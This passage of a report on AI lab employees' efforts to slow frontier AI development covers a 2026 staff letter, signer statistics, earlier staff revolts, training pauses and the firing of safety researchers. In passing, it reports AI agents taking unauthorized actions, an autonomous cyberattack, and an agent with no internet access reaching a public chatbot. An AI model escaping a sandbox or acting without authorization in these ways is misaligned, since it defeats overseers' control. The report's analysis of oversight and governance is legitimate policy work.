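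Less than six years after Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety, Coxon resigned from Anthropic because it was racing too. He had moved there from OpenAI, and decided that neither company was acceptable.

Anthropic's founders would argue that the race was coming anyway and that they have improved how companies run it. For example, other labs published safety frameworks after Anthropic did. Anthropic also gives safety researchers somewhere else to work. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had led its alignment work, moved there in August 2024. A rival that wants to hire such people makes their threats to leave OpenAI more credible, which should strengthen their voice. But it also makes leaving more attractive, so OpenAI may lose them.

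Whether Anthropic's founding sped up AI overall depends on what would have happened without it. If Google and others would have competed with OpenAI just as hard, the extra competitor changed little, and the safety practices it spread could easily outweigh the harm. If OpenAI would otherwise have had a comfortable lead, the founders may have removed the best chance for one company to pause alone without giving up much. Nobody can test which account is right, and people who work at Anthropic have an obvious reason to prefer the first.

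Improve the News reports that Sutskever also started a rival AI company in 2024. A researcher who leaves because labs are racing, and then founds a lab, needs to explain how hers will avoid the same pressure once it has investors and competitors. She could write a condition for stopping into its founding documents and have it enforced by someone who doesn't profit from continuing. If she waits until the company is successful, her own staff may have good reasons not to stop.

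## What did the staff letters ask for, and who signed them?

A public letter lets hundreds of employees speak together without leaving, whereas someone who resigns usually speaks alone. It also shows them how many colleagues share their worry. How much pressure it puts on an employer depends on what the signers ask for and whom they ask.

### Three earlier letters

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, organized the best-known letter in March 2023. It called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. AISafety.info's *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that one was Elon Musk, who had just founded his own AI company, xAI, but hadn't announced it yet. A few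 DeepMind researchers signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not, and no lab announced a pause.

Some people who wanted to go slower thought the most important time to pause was still to come. One writer argued on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it would be just before training a model that could make humans obsolete, though the writer also favored slowing down immediately.

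The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published the second letter in May 2023. Its single sentence said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, as did many of their senior researchers. Signing was easy because the sentence didn't commit anyone to any action.

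In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went much further, asking for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Geoffrey Hinton signed, but the heads of the leading labs did not. None of these letters was specifically for lab staff, and there is no reliable count of how many lab staff signed.

### What the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" requested

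*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, came only from employees of AI companies. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

The signers argue that leading labs think they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They say society may therefore need "the option to buy time," but no company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow everyone down together. They ask the US government to back an international effort to build the technical means and the governance arrangements for deliberately pacing "automated AI development."

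The request does not require anyone to slow down. It contains no deadline, no budget and no test for when to use the tools. Its scope is also unclear. Read strictly, it covers research that AI systems do themselves, which is hard to separate from the rest of a lab's work. Axios reports that Anthropic had disclosed in June that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's internal code. Lauren Deason, a Meta engineer who signed, commented that people would need much more clarity about what the ability to pace AI means.

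The signers didn't specify the tools. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted to start with transparency, so that the public and policymakers know what labs are training and using internally. Governments would then need a way to verify compliance with an international agreement. Mowshowitz points to research by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) showing that a model's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly if the developer reports enough information. An inspector might then rerun a sample of a lab's reported calculations and check that the results match, but would still need a way to find computers the lab hadn't declared.

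"Pace" is ambiguous too. In Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Daniel Eth compares a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take it from 65 to 10,000 miles per hour. On that reading, a signer could be happy with AI's current speed and worry only about a sudden acceleration.

### Who signed

Dario Amodei signed, as did Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed. Other senior signers were Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist; Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google.

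Some signers had left OpenAI and now worked for its competitors, including Jan Leike at Anthropic and John Schulman at Thinking Machines. Jacob Coxon signed six weeks before he resigned from Anthropic. Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously missing.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI wrote that progress might one day be so fast "that the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement." Anthropic cited its own research on AI that improves itself and said its chief executive had signed.

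The letter had 1,134 signers on 28 July, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The next day one copy had 1,171, and Mowshowitz counted 1,224. Within days the total was over 1,290, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, and Willison (2026) put it at 1,324 on 2 August.

A copy of the signer list from the first evening shows that 533 of the 1,134 signers (47 percent) worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Almost a quarter, 267 people, signed anonymously. They may have feared their managers or just wanted to avoid attention from strangers.

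Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, estimated what share of each company had signed by that evening. He searched the letter's website for each company's name and divided by the number of employees on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduces his figures:

| Company | Estimated share who signed | Signers found on the website | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
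| Google, including DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

The signer counts are slightly unreliable because a search for "OpenAI" also finds comments that mention the company, but this makes little difference. With the 330 signers on the copied list, OpenAI's share would be 3.2 percent.

The LinkedIn figures are a bigger problem. Anyone can claim an employer there, some people forget to update their profiles when they leave, and others have no profile. Anthropic reportedly had about 5,300 employees when it went public in November, fewer than LinkedIn showed in July, although the company had probably grown in between. If it had 4,500 employees in July, 12 percent of them had signed.

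Google's figure is the least reliable because the 10,219 people appear to be mostly DeepMind staff, while the signers include people from elsewhere in Google, such as a security officer at Google Cloud. Google's parent company has well over 150,000 employees, and the 199 signers are about 0.1 percent of them. Up to about 2 percent of DeepMind's staff could have signed, depending on how many of the 199 work there.

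All three shares also include people who know little about how fast AI is advancing. Anthropic's 546 signers include a recruiter and a salesperson. But if 400 of them were researchers and engineers, and the company had 2,000 such staff, then 20 percent of its technical staff would have signed, about double the published share. Mowshowitz thinks the organizers concentrated on prominent people, and that far more than 4 percent of that group signed.

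The views of people who didn't sign are even harder to infer. Some will have disagreed, while others were on vacation, never saw the letter or dislike petitions. An anonymous poll of 200 randomly chosen researchers at each lab would be a much better guide to what staff believe.

### What mild wording gained and lost

The wording was broad enough for people with different views to sign, as their comments show. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. At OpenAI, Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. David Clyde, who works on pretraining there, was afraid of every path that didn't include "a near-future negotiated slowdown."

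Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). That may well describe most of them, but not Clyde.

Mowshowitz considers the wording about as strong as it could have been without losing important signers, and thinks the word "stop" would have driven many away. But readers can't tell from such mild wording how strongly any signer feels. Suppose 300 of 1,200 signers would also have signed a letter demanding a slowdown now. An official who reads the mild letter can't tell who those 300 are, or that they exist. A separate letter from them would show how worried they are, but the official might dismiss 300 people as a fringe.

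The careful wording didn't prevent misunderstanding either. A CNN story carried by ABC11 had the headline *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), but the signers had not called for one. A cautious signer could therefore be publicly associated with the stronger position.

A mild request is also easy to grant without changing much. The government could fund a small research program on verification while every lab kept training as before. The March 2023 letter failed, but because it named an action and a length of time, anyone could see that it had failed.

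The letter may have done more to connect staff than to influence Washington. Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at different labs, and in China and the United States, see that the others also want to slow down. Schulman gave a similar reason for signing. Pfaff thought emigration had helped East German protesters in much the same way. Researchers who had assumed that their rivals were all eager to race now had hundreds of names suggesting otherwise, and could contact the people who had signed.

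### When the chief executive signs the staff letter

Amodei could have delayed Anthropic's next model without signing anything, so his signature makes more sense as a request for help influencing other companies and countries. Many of his staff agreed with him about that, which made the letter mostly joint lobbying by managers and employees rather than dissent.

OpenAI's role was also unusual for a staff petition. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. A few days later, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) attributed the help to OpenAI researchers. Help from researchers alone would be ordinary staff organizing, but if executives edited the text, they had some control over what their employees would ask for in public. The two accounts don't establish whether executives were involved.

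Support from leaders makes signing safer, and probably brought in people who would otherwise have stayed quiet. It also makes each signature weaker evidence of dissent. At Anthropic, an employee who thought pacing was a mistake may have found it harder to say so after most of the founders had signed. Anthropic's 9.8 percent might therefore reflect how comfortable staff were signing as well as how worried they were.

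Signing was bolder at Meta. On the same day, Mark Zuckerberg published an essay arguing that wide access to "personal superintelligence" would protect people from a future controlled by a few companies and governments. His priorities were clearly different, though he didn't explicitly reject pacing. Meta's 62 signers may therefore be better evidence of willingness to disagree with an employer than Anthropic's 533.

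If Amodei, as chief executive, later opposed a workable system for pacing, staff could remind him that he had signed a request for one. But neither he nor any other signer promised to delay anything in the meantime. In the game between a researcher and a lab, the lab gives way because it expects the researcher to leave otherwise, and even 546 signatures don't create that expectation if nobody has threatened to leave.

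Some senior signers held stronger views than the letter expressed. By early September, Pachocki had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

### Why staff asked the government

Axios compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both would be better off if neither did. Suppose two labs get 3 points each if both slow down and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A lab gets 1 more point by racing than by slowing down, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 1 instead of 3.

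Now suppose a government can impose a penalty of 2 on any lab that races. If the other lab slows down, racing now yields 2 and slowing down yields 3. If the other lab races, racing yields −1 and slowing down yields 0. Slowing down is better in both cases, so both labs do it. This works only if the government can tell who is racing, which is a good reason to build the means of checking first. The government must also be able to penalize the labs that matter, and the United States can't fine a Chinese company for training a model in China.

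The numbers are based on the assumption that racing benefits whoever does it alone. A researcher who expects the winner's model to kill everyone, including the winner, would choose different numbers. She would need to judge whether one lab's restraint would make that outcome any less likely.

Signers gave other reasons for turning to the government. Geoff Penington of OpenAI pointed out that antitrust law makes it hard for companies to agree among themselves to slow down. Others thought private companies had no right to make the decision. Prakash Murugesan of Meta wanted scientists, engineers and publicly accountable officials to decide on safeguards together. Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI later dismissed, wrote that coordination through the government was necessary because companies' incentives favored a race.

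The government was already delaying models. Nolan describes two months in which the Trump administration restricted some frontier systems and released others, with few published rules. OpenAI, for example, had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6. Staff who wanted any slowdown to follow clear rules therefore had reason to ask the government for a better system, even if they didn't trust it very much.

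The drawback of addressing a staff letter to governments is that employees have much more leverage over their employer. In February 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees asked their own companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI's use, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. One of Mowshowitz's readers argued that staff letters work when they pressure management, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 when they demanded Altman's return. The reader compared *Pacing the Frontier* to letters from physicists who had helped build nuclear weapons but had little influence when they opposed them. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, found such letters very useful because they give politicians cover to act.

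By mid-September, the federal government had not given the signers what they wanted. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) describes legislators who were still divided, and *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reports Altman's statement that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for them. The lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws instead called on the companies to immediately agree on a framework for pacing, in a statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026). Schulman had hoped for something like this when he signed, since he wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

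### Critics on both sides

Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter was too soft. He was glad that the signers admitted AI research might accelerate beyond human control, and he welcomed their request for help. But he objected to the phrase "To realize AI's potential," because AI also has the potential to wipe people out. He doubted that security measures or oversight would be much use against a superintelligence that was improving itself. He would have preferred the letter to say that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control."

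Soares also thought that "emerging risks" was ambiguous. A reader could take it to mean that models sometimes break out of tests, while many signers were thinking of human extinction. Mowshowitz agreed, but defended the phrase because its ambiguity let people with either worry sign. I think Soares has the better argument about what the public should hear. The mild phrase helps collect signatures, but outsiders can't tell from it how bad some signers expect the outcome to be, which is what they most need to learn from the signers.

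According to Nolan, several outside experts thought the Hugging Face breach might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, at which the company had promised to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI hadn't confirmed whether the breach crossed that threshold. If it did, the OpenAI staff who signed could have asked their employer to keep an existing promise, without needing a new law or an international agreement.

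Other critics doubted the signers' motives. Stan reports that Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the labs could just stop. The AI Daily Brief lists accusations of virtue signaling and of regulatory capture, or getting the government to write rules that favor the companies it regulates. Established labs might welcome rules that make it harder for smaller companies to catch up, especially if the labs' own employees helped design them.

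Sinofsky's objection is fair to chief executives, who could delay a model tomorrow if they accepted the consequences. It is much less fair to an engineer who can't stop her company. She could stop working on the model, but if the race argument is right, that would achieve little.

The suspicion of regulatory capture is reasonable too, and some signers shared it. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI said his endorsement was conflicted and that he firmly opposed regulatory capture. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a pause would concentrate control of AI. He signed because he thought a mechanism invented during a crisis would be worse.

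The letter leaves out details that determine whether established labs would benefit. A limit on how fast the most advanced models may improve would mainly restrain the signers' own employers and give smaller companies time to catch up. A permanent ceiling that only the existing leaders had already reached would favor those leaders. A company could sincerely support pacing and still lobby for such a ceiling.

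## Have staff changed a company's decisions about pace?

The usual precedent for staff who want to stop a project is Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees, roughly 5 percent of the workforce, signed a letter against the work, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew its contract when it expired the following year. According to Gizmodo, she said the backlash had been terrible for the company.

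Google changed its decision about Maven, a Pentagon contract, and an executive named the backlash as a reason. But the concession cost Google little. Its leaders had told staff that the contract was worth $9 million, and its parent company took in more than $110 billion in 2017. Google also finished the work it had already promised, and the Pentagon carried on with other contractors. A pause in training would cost a frontier lab much more, so Maven is weak evidence that staff could get a lab to pause.

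### OpenAI's staff bring Altman back

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff made the biggest known threat to leave a frontier lab, but they used it to get their chief executive back. A nonprofit board controlled the company, and its directors had a duty to put OpenAI's mission ahead of investors' profits. On 17 November, they dismissed Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with them. Fortune (2024) recounts that Ilya Sutskever, a director and the chief scientist, had led the push to remove him.

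By Monday, most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Eventually, 738 of about 770 employees, or 96 percent, signed it. Sutskever was among them, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge*. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman was coming back.

The signers threatened to join a new research team that Altman would lead at Microsoft, Fortune (2023) reported. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered a job to anyone who wanted to leave, and another article in Fortune (2023) concludes that this forced the board to act. Microsoft also promised to match the signers' pay, so they risked little by leaving and could expect to keep the same colleagues and boss. Staying was risky because a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion might have collapsed without Altman.

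The invented figures used earlier assume that each departure costs a lab $20 million and that half of those who threaten to leave do so. Under those assumptions, 738 signers represent an expected loss of about $7.4 billion, 12 times the assumed cost of delaying a training run by six weeks. The true cost would probably have been higher, since hardly anyone would have been left to train replacements.

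Microsoft's offer also removed the best reason a cautious director could have had for holding out. A director who thought OpenAI was moving too fast might have been willing to let the company collapse to slow AI down. But if nearly all the staff moved to Microsoft, they would do much the same research for a richer employer with no nonprofit board above them, so OpenAI's collapse wouldn't slow AI very much.

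Investors also pressed the board to bring Altman back, and Sutskever's change of mind divided the directors who had dismissed Altman. But investors couldn't remove the directors, and their shares would have been worth little without the staff. The staff's threat was therefore the main reason for the reversal, though the threat might well have failed without Microsoft.

The dispute's connection to pace is less clear. Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI after Altman's return, concluded that a loss of trust had caused the dismissal, not concerns about safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss him, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.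 These accounts are compatible, because a board that doesn't trust its chief executive's reports can't tell whether he should slow down, even if it isn't seeking a particular slowdown.

So the revolt shouldn't be described as a vote for speed. Jan Leike publicly called on the board to resign six months before he quit because he thought OpenAI was neglecting safety. Like many signers, he may have thought the board had handled the dismissal badly and was about to destroy the company.

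The revolt still weakened the people best placed to order a stop. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman lost their seats. Their successors could still dismiss a chief executive who refused to halt a dangerous training run, but they would have to consider whether the staff would follow him to a competitor. Senior employees had reportedly complained to the old board about Altman, which contributed to his dismissal. A worried researcher who went over his head after 2023 would be appealing to directors who had seen what happened to their predecessors. The staff's threat to leave together showed their power, but it also made it harder for any one of them to be heard by the board.

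### The president's political donations

In 2026, OpenAI's staff won a dispute without threatening to leave. Greg Brockman, the company's president, and his wife, Anna, had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts) that backs pro-AI candidates for Congress. Some OpenAI employees saw the gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation, so the dispute was about who would set limits on AI companies, not about a particular training run.

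Employees first complained to OpenAI's global affairs team. At a tense meeting in May, they pressed the team's head, Chris Lehane, to clarify how OpenAI was connected to the super PAC, one employee told Transformer (*OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*). On 1 June, OpenAI said in a post that no outside political group spoke for it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed the post for employees that day (Lovely, 2026, *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*). The preview suggests that OpenAI wrote the post partly for its own staff.

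Ten days later, Brockman wrote to staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC, Leading the Future, had become "so much of a distraction for people here." He added that he and his wife had no plans to donate more "at this time" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). The super PAC had expected another $25 million from them.

When Brockman told staff about his decision, he mentioned the effect on them, which is evidence that most cases lack. But he may already have been having doubts before the meeting with Lehane. Leading the Future had said in February that the second donation would arrive by the end of March, more than a month before that meeting, and it had not. Brockman also said in a May interview that he disagreed with some of the group's spending, and outsiders were criticizing him too. Staff pressure probably made him more willing to stop, and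 almost certainly explains why he told staff about the decision.

In July, seven current OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports candidates who favor tighter safety rules, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). The Brockmans had already given more than 100 times that amount to the other side, and the donation they held back is about 116 times as large as the employees' gifts. If complaints inside the company account for even a tenth of the decision to hold it back, the employees achieved far more by complaining than by donating.

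Staff had an unusually good chance of winning because the money was Brockman's own, so OpenAI lost nothing when he kept it. Leading the Future had also taken $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and could carry on without him. Brockman promised nothing about later donations. Transformer doubted that OpenAI was as distant from the super PAC as it claimed, because one of the PAC's operatives had described the company as a "corporate funder" with "a say."

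### Why OpenAI paused training

OpenAI's slowdown that summer was about pace itself, and it followed the breach at Hugging Face. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model tries things and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, while smaller runs and other research continued.

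Some people credited the staff. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a post by Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher's pseudonym, that reads "Pacing the frontier success story?" OpenAI announced the slowdown three weeks after that letter and used the word "pacing" to describe it.

The timing counts against this explanation. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and immediately halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. The letter came out on 28 July, so it cannot have caused the first halt. It could have influenced the two-week pause, which also dates from late July, or the decision to keep the largest run on hold.

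OpenAI also had a reason to slow down that did not depend on the staff letter. On 7 August it determined that the hacking ability of Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "critical" threshold, at which its Preparedness Framework required a pause (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). David Robinson had helped to draft that framework before he resigned. Staff may therefore have influenced the slowdown through a rule written when the danger was hypothetical and promising to stop required no immediate sacrifice. OpenAI now plans to rewrite the framework, so staff who work on the new draft may have more influence than those who sign another letter.

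Some evidence suggests that executives feared losing people. The Information reported on 23 July that the breach had "spooked" employees. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, argued that more researchers would have left without a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Several senior people concerned with safety or ethics had just left, including Johannes Heidecke, Sandhini Agarwal and Chloé Bakalar. If Freedman is right, the lab acted as the game between a researcher and a lab predicts, making a concession before anybody had to threaten to leave. But he was an outsider, and nothing OpenAI said publicly confirms his account.

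Politicians were also pressing the company. Members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article posted by the office of Representative Ted Lieu. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported online suspicions that the pause was marketing, or that a lab could cite safety to explain a training run that was going badly. Outsiders can't easily rule out either explanation, but both fit poorly with the breach, which was real and embarrassing.

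The slowdown was limited. Altman still expected to release a new model soon and said the delay would affect later ones. On 28 August, ten days after the announcement, OpenAI began training the more powerful model mentioned earlier. Whether or not this was the run it had been holding, the company was still building stronger models. By early September it had also begun to release Astra (Fortune, 2026). Altman had promised that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime" while the field worked out shared standards, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). He did not say how long any such action would last.

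The new monitoring in OpenAI's announcement might slow the company more than the pause did, though it drew less notice. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring would add roughly 20 percent to the cost of the computing it covers. If it covered half of a project's computing, the whole project would need 10 percent more, which would add about five weeks to a year's work unless the company bought more chips. A researcher who wants a slower pace might therefore achieve more by arguing for an expensive safeguard than by asking for a two-week pause. The safeguard would also be useful to colleagues who don't want to slow down.

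On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send queries to a public chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company then paused training of its most advanced models again. Micah Carroll, who had signed the July letter and helped lead OpenAI's preparations for self-improving AI, wrote that the company would not resume running its most capable models at all until the systems were more secure.

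As far as is known, this escape was much less serious than the July attack, which involved hundreds of agents. Yet the company responded by stopping its most capable models altogether, so it seems to have become more willing to stop. The staff letter and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic both came between the two incidents and may have contributed. OpenAI's new rules also came in that period and may have contributed. They told its safety, security and research teams to halt any activity that had set off a serious alarm if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. A second failure soon after the company had announced better controls was also more embarrassing than the first. Staff pressure plausibly explains some of the September response, but the evidence doesn't show how much.

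### Anthropic's pauses and Amodei's essays

On 14 August, according to Axios, Anthropic said that a pause on its most capable models would not be required if developers followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. On 1 September, it disclosed that it had already paused some training for several weeks after its models took unauthorized actions.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the pause covered only some tests of hacking ability and the riskier reinforcement-learning environments (simulated tasks in which a model practices) used for unreleased models. Most of this training had resumed by the time the public learned about the pause.

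Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions that leaders and many employees had signed the July letter. But it presents the measures as responses to the incidents, and brings up the letter when discussing what the company will do next. Nolan adds that Anthropic had been moving about 150 product engineers to security work since April, three months before the letter. Staff may have argued for the reassignment privately, but the summer's public protests can't explain it.

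Amodei published his September essay four days after Coxon resigned, but he gave other reasons for writing it. The essay committed Anthropic to only one step it would take alone, which was to admit outside evaluators. It changed Anthropic's public position on pace but did not delay a model.

In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz reports that Amodei denied that any security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay, and said he would extend it if necessary. This makes the November delay the most interesting case for anyone looking for staff influence, since the summer's incidents alone could explain why both companies paused then.

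Several other explanations remain. Amodei wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, which are good reasons to slow down whether or not any employee had complained. In the November essay, he also presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as showing that the company believes in the principles he wants Congress to make law, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. A chief executive who asks for such a law is more convincing if his own company has already slowed down.

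Staff could have influenced Amodei without ever objecting. He believes responsible practices attract good recruits, so he has a reason to adopt them before anyone threatens to leave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, generally likes this effect but worries it could mislead other companies. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice she doesn't care much about, and the companies she turned down would then overestimate how much it matters to recruits. Mowshowitz also thinks even the standard Anthropic is setting for other companies is "woefully inadequate."

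Anthropic's leaders also agreed with many of the concerns staff raised, and several had signed the July letter themselves, so it is nearly impossible to say what they would have done if nobody had objected. An employee who has spent years persuading a chief executive that alignment is difficult may influence a delay more than anyone who signs a letter the week before, but to outsiders the chief executive would appear to have decided independently.

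The delay slowed Anthropic much more than it slowed AI development overall. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were two months ahead, a six-week delay would use up about 70 percent of its lead. But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This is unsurprising, since other companies kept training and Anthropic continued smaller-scale research. Even if staff were entirely responsible for the delay, by this estimate they would have postponed those capabilities by less than a week.

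The estimate leaves out any indirect effects of the delay. If the delay led one competitor to wait too, or made a law slightly more likely, these effects could easily be larger than three days. They could also be zero if competitors used the six weeks to catch up.

### How far staff pressure explains each decision

| Case | What staff wanted | Their lever | What the company decided | Credit due to staff |
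|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | An end to work on Maven | A letter and about a dozen resignations | Not to renew the contract | High |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | Altman back and the board gone | 738 threats to leave, with jobs waiting | To reinstate him and replace most of the board | High, with help from Microsoft |
| OpenAI, May to July 2026 | Distance from a super PAC | Complaints to executives | To disown it publicly; Brockman planned no second donation | High for the statement, moderate for the donation |
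| OpenAI, July and August 2026 | A way to pace AI; for some, a slowdown | A letter and fear of departures | A two-week training pause, with the largest run on hold | Low for the first halt, uncertain for the rest |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | The same | The same, after Coxon's resignation | A second pause | Uncertain |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | The same | A letter that its leaders also signed | A pause of several weeks in risky training | Low |
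| Anthropic, November 2026 | The same | The letter, public warnings and Coxon's resignation | A delay of at least six weeks | Uncertain, probably modest |

Staff deserve the most credit where they made a specific demand of their own employer. Google's staff made demands about a contract, and OpenAI's staff made demands about a chief executive in 2023 and a super PAC in 2026. The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the government for tools, so the pauses their employers disclosed a few weeks later were not what the signers had asked for.

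The cases also differ in how much the companies or their directors lost by conceding. Google lost very little by dropping Maven, and OpenAI lost nothing by dropping the donation. The directors lost their seats by reinstating Altman, but doing so saved the company. Delaying a frontier model is expensive, and no lab is known to have done it mainly because its staff insisted.

No frontier lab has publicly faced hundreds of employees threatening to leave unless it delayed a model, although a threat of mass resignation worked at OpenAI in 2023. Some researchers have resigned over pace one at a time, and more than a thousand people have signed a letter. A mass threat over pace would be harder to organize than the one in 2023. Almost everyone at OpenAI wanted the company to survive, while staff disagree about whether a pause would help. Microsoft could also offer the OpenAI staff the same work under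 the same boss. People who leave because AI is moving too fast would mostly have to find different work, unless they joined a competitor that was moving just as fast.

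## What happens to staff who press the point, and what does the law protect?

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, normally lets a company fire people without giving a reason. Staff who stay and keep objecting therefore depend on their employer's tolerance, unless a law protects what they did. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company says they mishandled sensitive information, but the three say this was a pretext.

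### The October dismissals

Balesni and Korbak had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety organizations that OpenAI had allowed to examine its records of the attack. Wang was a program manager on the safety team. The three later wrote a letter crediting her with coining the word "pacing," according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

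All three wanted people to be able to read a model's intermediate reasoning and spot trouble in it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) recounts that in July 2025 they co-authored a paper arguing that this can help detect risks, though it is imperfect and may not last. On 1 September 2026, The Information published an article about the technique behind Astra, OpenAI's new model. The technique reportedly improves performance but makes the model's reasoning harder to see. Eight days later, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) published questions to OpenAI, including why it had deployed a model it acknowledged was "less monitorable."

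OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. At meetings in September, its security staff asked all three to open their own phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) takes this account from a Wall Street Journal report. Some of the three had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI considered Signal unapproved but said that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

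OpenAI has publicly described the misconduct only in general terms. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company found a pattern of violations and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It has not publicly said what the information was or who received it.

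The three gave different accounts of what they were told. Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR, and that a guard then walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organizations, and he denied ever sharing its intellectual property. Wang said the reason given was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that its IT staff never removed it when she asked. Her explanation covers why she still had access, but not whether she used it after she stopped needing it.

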